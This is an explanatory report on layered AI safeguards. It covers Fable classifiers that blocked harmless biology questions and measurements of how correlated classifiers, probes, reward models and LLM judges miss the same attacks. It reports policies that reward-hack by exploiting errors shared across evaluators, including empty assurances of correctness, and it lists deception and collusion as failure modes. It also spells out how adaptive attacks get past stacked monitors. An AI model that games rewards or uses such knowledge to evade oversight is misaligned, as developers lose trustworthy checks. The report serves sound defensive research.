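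When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, Claude usually passes it to a less capable Opus model and tells the user which model answered. Because the user still gets an answer, a false alarm does less harm, and developers can set a more cautious threshold. Users can still be charged for a request that was blocked by mistake. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude has written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier.

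### Complaints about blocked questions

Fable 5's classifiers blocked many harmless requests when it launched in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected complaints from users whose questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and cancer research had triggered the classifiers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects.

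*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology requests at launch because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer switches to Opus on biology questions.

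Another complaint was that Anthropic had at first hidden the safeguards that limited Fable's help with AI development. The company told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It apologised, promised to make the safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The system card for Fable 5.1 defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is "not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a student's question about mitochondria is a false positive, but blocking a pharmacologist who is designing a drug is not, because Anthropic intends to block drug design on Fable. Both are false refusals if the requests are harmless. Better training can fix the student's problem, but the pharmacologist needs either a different policy or an exemption.

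Exemptions require someone to judge who is asking, which can be as hard as judging the request. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a request that the biological classifiers flagged in May 2026. A user at a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. Anthropic pointed out that vaccine developers often use the same methods as someone engineering a dangerous pathogen.

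Later models have not all become more permissive. Anthropic extended Fable's biological safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5 and temporarily widened the safety margin for cybersecurity, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Fable itself has become even more permissive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The drop in blocks alone can't confirm this, because raising the thresholds would also reduce blocks.

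## What it means for two checks to be independent

Anthropic's probe and classifier worked better together than either did alone, perhaps because they make different mistakes. The same idea can justify giving each target its own signal. The argument has three premises:

1. Developers may specify any one target wrongly, or train a signal that represents it badly.
2. Separate signals make their mistakes on different cases.
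3. When one signal is wrong, the combination rule lets a correct one prevail.

If all three hold, an error in one signal will usually be caught by another.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) contrasts looking for a single safety technique that is dependable enough alone with defence in depth, which stacks several fallible ones. Dung and Mai favour defence in depth because no known technique is dependable enough. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. This supports the first premise but is a problem for the rest of the argument, because three techniques failed at once.

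One objection to separating signals is that it creates more places for a mistake. If each of ten signals has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a response, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. The list of targets and the rule for combining the signals can also be wrong. However, a developer can correct one named rule more easily than a fault somewhere inside an overall score. That is a good reason to separate signals even if their errors coincide, but it only helps once somebody has noticed the fault.

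### Spare checks and separate jobs

Redundancy means having several checks on one target, while division of labour means having one check for each target. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an example of redundancy, the protection system of the CANDU nuclear reactor. Two differently designed computers each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, so if one misses a dangerous condition, the other can still stop the reactor.

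Llama 2's two reward models mostly measure different things, so an error in the safety score may have no second check. If the safety model misses a dangerous answer, the helpfulness model may correctly give that answer a high score because it does what the user asked. Rewards for factual errors and irrelevance have the same gap, since a false sentence can be relevant.

A signal for one target can also carry information about another. Meta's helpfulness model did nearly as well on safety as its safety model, which provided some accidental redundancy, although the two shared training data.

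Redundant checks also help a developer find errors, because if two checks on the same safety rule give opposite results, one of them must be wrong. When helpfulness and safety scores differ, both may be right, as with the explanation of a Ponzi scheme in Meta's examples.

The number of signals in a system is a poor guide to how well any one target is protected. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough for safety, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. If each of the ten signals covers a different target, the system still has a 10% chance of missing a response that violates just one target, even if the signals are independent.

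### How often two checks miss together

Two checks fail independently if a miss by one makes a miss by the other on the same input no more likely. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful inputs that each check misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that both miss:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

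The first term is the chance that both checks miss if they are independent, and the second adds the effect of correlation. For two checks that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
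| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

A small correlation matters more when the checks are better. With a correlation of 0.1, the weaker pair's joint misses nearly double, while the stronger pair's increase by a factor of eleven.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second check can still help when its errors are correlated with the first's. In the 5.5% case, it stops 45% of the harmful inputs that the first check misses. But a less accurate check can be a better addition if its errors are different. If a developer's existing check misses 10% of harmful inputs, adding one that independently misses 30% leaves 3% undetected, while adding one that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5%. Similarly, Dung and Mai recommend that research priorities often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that share the common weaknesses.

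Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of checks with different miss rates. If one check misses 10% and the other 1%, ρ can't exceed about 0.30. At that value, the weaker check misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection, even though 0.30 looks like a mild correlation.

The formula also assumes that both checks read the same input. An attacker might get the same harmful question past each of two checks, but only by wording it differently for each. The checks then fail together if failures are counted by question, but not if they are counted by prompt, because one of them would flag any single wording. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish both counts from what an attacker can achieve against the assembled system, where one safeguard may alter the prompt before the next one reads it. A result for one of these three measures can't be used in place of a result for another.

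### Why separate checks make the same mistakes

Two checks can have no parts in common and still fail together, because some inputs are hard for both. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are plain, and each check misses 2% of them. The other 10% use obscure technical language, and each check misses 82% of those. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of request, both checks miss 6.8% of harmful requests, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all harmful requests.

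Bishop describes a theoretical analysis from the 1980s that reached this conclusion for computer programs, and a more hopeful later refinement in which the hard inputs can differ between programs. If each check in the example had trouble with a different 10% of requests, both would miss only 0.36%, less than if their misses were independent. This is a reason to build checks by different methods.

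Checks for language models often share more than hard inputs. Two checks may have the same base model, as Sparrow's reward models did, or be based on the same policy text. They may also learn from the same data, or from raters with the same habits, such as the OpenAI raters who favoured a US hotline number. A shared grader, the person or model that decides which answers count as harmful, can pass its errors to both.

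Two safety classifiers can have different names but the same training data. If that data contains no harmful requests in Swahili, both may miss such requests. Using different base models might help, because they can generalise differently from the same examples, but different names are weak evidence that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

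In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write the same program using different models, tools and programming languages. One task was to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs made the same specific mistake of using the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger, so they would outvote a correct program.

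Suppose two classifiers have different base models, data and raters, but their developers used the same policy, which omits doxing. Raters who follow the policy will accept a reply that reveals a stranger's address, and both classifiers will learn to allow such replies. A test won't expose the problem if its grader uses the same policy, because the grader will count both verdicts as correct.

Even with an accurate grader, the overall correlation might not reveal the problem. Suppose neither classifier ever catches doxing, which makes up 1% of harmful requests, and each independently misses about 9% of the rest. Then ρ is only 0.09, and the classifiers look nearly independent.

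Bishop identifies the specification as the main source of faults shared by separately written programs. In one project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote software to protect a nuclear reactor. All the faults found in testing came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification. Five of them each appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the specification differently, and two appeared in two programs. Separate teams therefore gave some protection against an unclear specification, but they would give much less against a requirement that was clear and wrong.

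For that reason, Bishop suggests using diversity at a higher level, such as protective systems that work in different ways, instead of more programs with "high conformity to the wrong specification". For a chatbot, this could mean adding a check that doesn't start from the policy text. Sparrow's general rule against harm partly served this purpose, as did the human reviewers who judged OpenAI's safe-completions without seeing its policy.

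Failures can also coincide because of where developers measure them. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests by itself, and two checks each independently miss 10% of harmful requests. With either check alone, 1% of harmful requests get a harmful answer. Multiplying the two results gives 0.01% for both checks together, but the true figure is 0.1%, because the chatbot's own refusals hide both checks' misses on the same 90% of requests. Bishop calls this error masking and found it in the reactor programs.

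Noise in the grader can make checks look more different than they are. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model grade the same responses twice, its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of cases. Two safeguards that led to identical responses could therefore have received different results. The researchers avoided this by giving each distinct response a single verdict.

### When a correct signal loses

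If the safety signal is right and the helpfulness signal favours a dangerous answer, a weighted sum of the two can still favour that answer. Averaging redundant checks creates the same problem, because one confident mistake can outweigh a correct warning. A correct warning is guaranteed to stop the answer only if any single check can block it.

Such a veto also lets every mistaken warning prevail. If two checks wrongly flag shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless requests, the system refuses

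f₁ + f₂ − (share that both flag).

Two checks that each flag 2% of harmless requests could together refuse anywhere from 2% to 4% of them. Ten independent checks with the same rate would refuse about 18%. Overlap in false alarms is useful because two false alarms about the same request cause only one refusal. A developer would ideally have checks that miss different harmful requests but raise false alarms about the same harmless ones. Shared causes may well produce both kinds of overlap, so reducing the overlap in misses could increase false refusals.

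The combined false refusal rate can also be higher than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results of safeguards they had tested one at a time and predicted a false refusal rate of 60% for the whole stack. The actual rate was 83%. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model generates its reply, which may be part of the reason.

Requiring a majority reduces false alarms. If three independent checks each flag 2% of harmless requests, and two must agree before the system blocks anything, it wrongly refuses about 0.1%. But if each check misses 10% of harmful requests, the system misses 2.8%, compared with 1% for two checks that can each block alone. Bishop makes a similar comparison for control software and finds that two programs that trigger a safe action whenever they disagree can be up to three times less risky than a majority vote among three. Acting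 on any disagreement works well for a reactor, where shutting down is safe, but refusing isn't always safe for a chatbot, for example when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach.

### Training that finds joint misses

Even two genuinely independent checks can fail together during training. Suppose each misses 1 in 100 harmful outputs. Both miss 1 in 10,000, which sounds reassuring. But if training produces 10,000 harmful outputs, the chance that at least one gets past both checks is

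1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

In reinforcement learning, even a single output that both checks miss can matter, because it can earn a high reward and make the policy more likely to write others like it. The joint miss rate soon rises above 1 in 10,000, since that figure described outputs the policy wrote before it learned to produce ones that both checks miss.

Independence still delays the first joint miss considerably. If the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one joint miss would be above 99% after 1,000 harmful outputs. If the checks were independent and a third independent check also missed 1%, the chance that all three miss the same output at least once would be 1% after 10,000. A developer can also keep one check out of training, so the policy gets no reward for fooling it. The policy may still learn to fool that check indirectly if the check shares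 a weakness with those used in training.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a related case, in which a developer averages the scores of several judges and picks the highest-scoring of K candidate responses. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.5, ten judges are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between judges and leaves the errors they share.

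Searching more candidates makes the remaining errors matter more, because the highest score tends to go to a response that the judges overrate. Assuming very large errors are rare, Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overrating that grows with √(log K), where K is the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log K, so keeping the limit the same would take twice as many effectively independent judges, which may be impossible if the judges are strongly correlated.

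Developers can't find a shared error by looking for disagreement among judges. Suppose three judges all give a response 8 out of 10. Its quality might be 8, or it might be 5 with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so Afrin and Shihab conclude that only outside evidence, or an extra assumption, can tell the two cases apart. The outside evidence also has to be good, because if a developer uses a stronger judge as the standard, any random mistakes it makes will look like an error common to all the others.

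### Whether alignment techniques share failure modes

Dung and Mai ask the same question about whole approaches to alignment. They compare seven techniques:

- RLHF.
- RLAIF, which replaces human ratings with an AI system's ratings based on written rules.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.
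- Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits tasks among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

They then consider seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. "Cost" means developers may be unwilling to pay for the technique or accept weaker performance. "Capability" means AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. "Deception" means a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development. "Collusion" means AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight. "Emergent misalignment" means training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas. "Evaluation" means judging an answer is not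 much easier than producing it. "Generalisation" means a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
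| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit into current training methods, but they have almost the same weaknesses, so Dung and Mai consider it risky to rely on these three alone. Debate and representation engineering have far fewer weaknesses in common, and only dangerous generalisation clearly affects both. They consider this pair promising but note that nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

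The comparison covers techniques for training and designing models but not monitoring at deployment, so it doesn't assess classifier layers. It does apply to separate reward models. If a developer uses one for helpfulness and another for safety in the same RLHF run, both belong in the table's first row, and splitting the reward removes none of the five weaknesses listed there.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table's entries are their judgements, not measurements. Some are debatable. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques marked "yes" for the same failure mode also don't necessarily fail on the same occasions. For example, RLHF and debate both depend on human judges and could both break down as AI systems become more capable, but debate might keep working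 at a capability level where ordinary ratings no longer do.

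## Measurements of whether separate checks fail together

Dung and Mai's table records their judgements about which techniques share weaknesses. Other researchers have counted how often checks fail together, but in each study all the checks had the same target, such as helpfulness or blocking harmful requests. The results are therefore much better evidence about redundant checks on one target than about whether, for example, a helpfulness model and a safety model make mistakes on the same responses.

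### Reward models that differ only by chance

A simple way to get several reward models for one target is to repeat the training with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the model's starting weights. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five small T5 language models that differed only in their seeds, then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds. They did this for three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and writing summaries that agree with their source. This produced 25 reward models for each combination of task and size, all with the same target and training labels.

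The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest helpfulness models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for helpfulness and for Reddit summaries. Models with the same pretraining seed were more likely to overrate the same responses. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty, because the policy adapted to the quirks of the reward model training it.

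Errors that differ between models are the kind that averaging can cancel. Ensembles of five reward models resisted reward hacking better than single models, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers first had to put the five models' scores on a common scale. They did this by adding a small penalty to the loss,

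η · (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²,

where η is a small constant. This pulls the two scores in each pair towards a total of zero.

All five reward models shared some errors, and the policies learned to exploit them. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. Changing the seed can't remove a bias in the labels, so reward models trained on different people's judgements might have shared fewer errors.

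Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of a dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both models were pretrained on the same data, so the gap between their scores may understate the reward hacking.

### Four evaluators and a late collapse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems, using evaluators from different developers. The reward depended on an evaluator's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty assurances that its answer had to be right.

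The reward was then changed to the average log-probability of "Yes" from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. All four had the same target, the correctness of the answer. Averaging logarithms gives a low probability more weight than an ordinary average does. If three evaluators give "Yes" a 99% probability and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 31%. The reward became smoother with four evaluators, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, after the policy found stock phrases that most of them accepted.

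This result is less encouraging than that of Eisenstein and colleagues, which may be due to differences in training. Eisenstein and colleagues used a KL penalty, which is absent from the objective that Rentschler and Roberts describe. Rentschler and Roberts also deliberately trained far past the point where accuracy stopped improving. Their four evaluators were general language models answering a yes/no question. The researchers suspect that such models tend to agree with whatever they read, which could make all four wrong in the same direction.

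Showing the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, though accuracy still slipped slightly. At 10%, accuracy stayed stable. Judgements of helpfulness or harm mostly lack the answer keys that maths problems have, so developers would need reliable human labels or some other outside evidence.

Disagreement among the evaluators can't replace this evidence, because it doesn't reveal an error they share. Afrin and Shihab show that low disagreement can even accompany a less accurate average. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u that is specific to that judge. With J judges,

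variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u),

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between the judges' scores and their average. The shared error c affects the first quantity but not the second. With invented values for two panels of four judges:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
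| 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

The panel whose judges disagree ten times as much gives the more accurate average, so a developer who chose the more unanimous panel would get the less accurate one.

When checks are compared with an outside standard, the standard's own errors can be mistaken for errors the checks share. To avoid this, Afrin and Shihab suggest using two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer checker and a judge that isn't in the ensemble. Taking the covariance between the errors measured against each standard then removes the standards' own noise.

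### A probe and two outside classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues used their stored attacks to examine why Anthropic's probe and separate classifier worked better together than either did alone. For comparison, they added a second classifier about a third the size of the first. The probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did. Combining the two classifiers brought only a modest gain.

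All three checks had the same target and learned from the same kind of data. The probe's training labels even came from another constitutional classifier. The checks still differed, which suggests that processing an exchange in different ways can make checks somewhat independent, even without different data. But the probe also used a different base model from the other two, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from reading activations.

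Two classifiers can also rank thousands of exchanges differently and still miss the same few attacks, so the correlation between their scores can differ from the correlation between their misses. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results, although equal weights worked nearly as well for combining the probe with the larger classifier.

### Seven safeguards around one model

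Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint misses directly, using seven safeguards meant to stop harmful requests:

- a filter for improbable text
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- a probe on an early layer of the protected model
- a probe on a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a method that takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt.

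The protected model was Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot from 2023. The researchers ran an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard, and repeated it three times with 100 harmful requests. They measured all three quantities they distinguish.

| Quantity | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | The harmful request, with a prompt tailored to each safeguard | Can an attacker get the same requests past each safeguard? |
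| Joint failure | The exact prompt | Do two safeguards miss the same input? |
| Assembled leak rate | Nothing, because the attack adapts to the whole system | How often does an attack on the real system succeed? |

The 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model had shared-vulnerability correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These figures aren't strong evidence of common weaknesses, because when the researchers repeatedly attacked Vicuna with no safeguard, the successes of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others, so any two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones.

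No pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that baseline. The highest pair exceeded it by 0.026, while the three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094. Adjusting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request reduced the average correlation for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards were still far from independent, which is a problem for an operator whatever the cause, but the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to the particular combination of safeguards.

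Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. This is weak evidence of independence, because the guard blocked almost everything in this test, so there were few misses to correlate.

The correlation between two safeguards' failures can be misleading when neither safeguard blocks anything. On 800 shared prompts, the text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1, but neither blocked a single prompt, so both results were the same as Vicuna's without a safeguard. The correlation doesn't show that the two methods have identical blind spots, because neither worked against this attack at its chosen threshold.

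The researchers predicted how often attacks would succeed against the combined safeguards by counting the requests that had got past every safeguard when each was tested alone. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the predicted rate was 47% of requests and the actual rate was 57%. The best of the six alone had a rate of 65%, so combining them helped less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone. With all seven safeguards, attacks succeeded on about 2% of requests, against 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to interpret.

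The assembled system refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, against a predicted 60. The 83 included 23 that no safeguard had caused Vicuna to refuse on its own. If the safeguards' false refusals had been independent, the separate results would have predicted 81 refusals rather than 60, so many of the false refusals fell on the same prompts. Interactions between the safeguards cancelled the benefit of this overlap. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the system refused 398.

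A second kind of attack changed which safeguard looked strong. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the first attack and 19% under the second, even though the second used only about a thirtieth as many prompts. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the baseline under either attack, but the baseline was 0.62 under the first and 0.30 under the second. A correlation measured under one attack may therefore be quite different under another.

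The researchers repeated the work with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, also from 2023. The attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and the three baseline estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely for a useful comparison. This suggests a general limitation of the method, which needs safeguards that fail often and is therefore least informative about good ones. The study also used only one set of 100 harmful requests and only one-message attacks, and its results may not hold for current models.

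Its labels came mostly from an automated grader. One author checked 618 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to grade, and counted more successful attacks than the grader did. With the author's labels, the baseline fell from 0.62 to 0.59 and none of the 15 pairs was above it, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the grader.

The middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 attacks, while Anthropic's probe let through only about 1.4% of stored attacks. These results may differ partly because the attack on Vicuna adapted to the probe, whereas people had written Anthropic's stored attacks to beat other systems. Anthropic's probe also read every layer of a much more capable model. Testers later found only one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's full system, but that system also had a separate classifier, so the result doesn't show how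 well the probe would resist attacks alone.

### Fixed rules and model-based judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared checks with less in common. It tested five gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, one recorded as GPT-5.5 and three of them Claude models. All five were meant to stop dangerous actions, and Yang tested them on the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

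The table shows how often two pairs missed a dangerous action, counting a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

| Pair | Missed by each | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent checks:

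n = ln(share that both miss) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. For the two Claude judges, this is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent check would. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, pairs of judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 independent checks, and the rules with any one judge were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. The median correlation was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for the rules with a judge.

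Using judges from different companies made little difference. In a further test on two of the three sets of examples, a DeepSeek judge had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with the other judges, but only 0.06 with the rules. This fits larger-scale evidence. According to Yang's summary, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from different vendors agree in most cases where both are wrong. On a question with three wrong options, two models choosing at random among them would agree only a third of the time.

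The rules also caught more of the judges' misses than another judge did. For every possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the group's misses the rules and the remaining judge would each catch. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22, with referrals counted as misses. A check's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. An extra pack of patterns for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges would have stopped every additional action it caught.

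Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent. A planned statistical test failed to establish independence, largely because there were too few cases that both missed. The rules also had an advantage on two of the three sets of examples, because their developers had tuned them on one and patched them after finding gaps with the other. On the third set, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions.

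Another team's collection of risky code was harder still. The rules missed 77% of the examples, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. When a set of rules was paired with a judge, their misses were about midway between complete overlap and independence, though they still overlapped less than those of two judges. Much of this overlap is probably because many of the examples were hard for every gate. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the gates, and someone who knew the rules' fixed patterns could try to avoid them.

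Simple rules looked almost independent in Yang's study, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filter and token statistic had correlations of up to about 0.63 with other safeguards. One reason is that those two safeguards blocked nothing or almost nothing under attack, so their results reflected Vicuna's own tendency to comply or refuse. Yang's rules stopped most of the dangerous actions, and the study scored the gates' verdicts without a protected model that could also refuse. Yang also tested every gate on the same actions, while the shared-vulnerability figures come from prompts tailored to each safeguard. Yang's rules could read a written description of each action that the judges didn't see, but removing it changed only 2 of the rules' 560 verdicts on dangerous actions.

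The two studies agree more closely about pairs of model-based checks, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. Yang compares the judges' correlations with a range of 0.30 to 0.75, apparently from an earlier version of the seven-safeguard study. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that in an earlier version, attacks on different safeguards used the same random choices, which can make the safeguards' failures look more alike than they are. Shared difficulty also contributes to both sets of results, and in Yang's study it accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on how it was calculated.

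The definition of a miss can change the correlation too. The GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. If a referral counts as a catch, the judge's miss rate is 1.4% and its correlations with the other judges are between 0.15 and 0.25. If it counts as a miss, the miss rate is 9.8% and the correlations are at least 0.33. The right definition depends on whether a person is there to review the action.

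### Which component refused

A guardrail in front of a chatbot has the same target as the chatbot's own safety training, and either can refuse a harmful request. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) told the guardrail's refusals apart from the chatbot's. When the guardrail blocked a prompt, it returned a fixed message and the chatbot never replied, so the researchers could count the guardrail's refusals by that message. They tested one text-only guardrail with two open-weight models, using 100 prompts in each test.

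| What the guardrail received | Refusals by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

In the last row, the evaluators gave the guardrail information it would never have in real use. Zhang and colleagues found that the code for several published tests makes it easy to do this by accident, because the code stores only one version of each prompt. Such tests can make a guardrail look far more effective than it would be for real users.

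A system can also refuse most harmful prompts while its guardrail does nothing. In another test on one of the models, a system whose guardrail could read the whole input refused all 100 harmful prompts, and the guardrail accounted for 99 of those refusals. A system whose guardrail could read only part of the input refused 91, and the guardrail accounted for none of them. A developer who looked only at the totals might think the second system had two working checks when it had one.

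The guardrail's share still doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused the same prompts without it. In an extreme case from Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment with Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the pattern of successful attacks was almost the same with and without it (correlation 0.965). Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. Developers can detect this only by running the same prompts through the model with the safeguard switched off.
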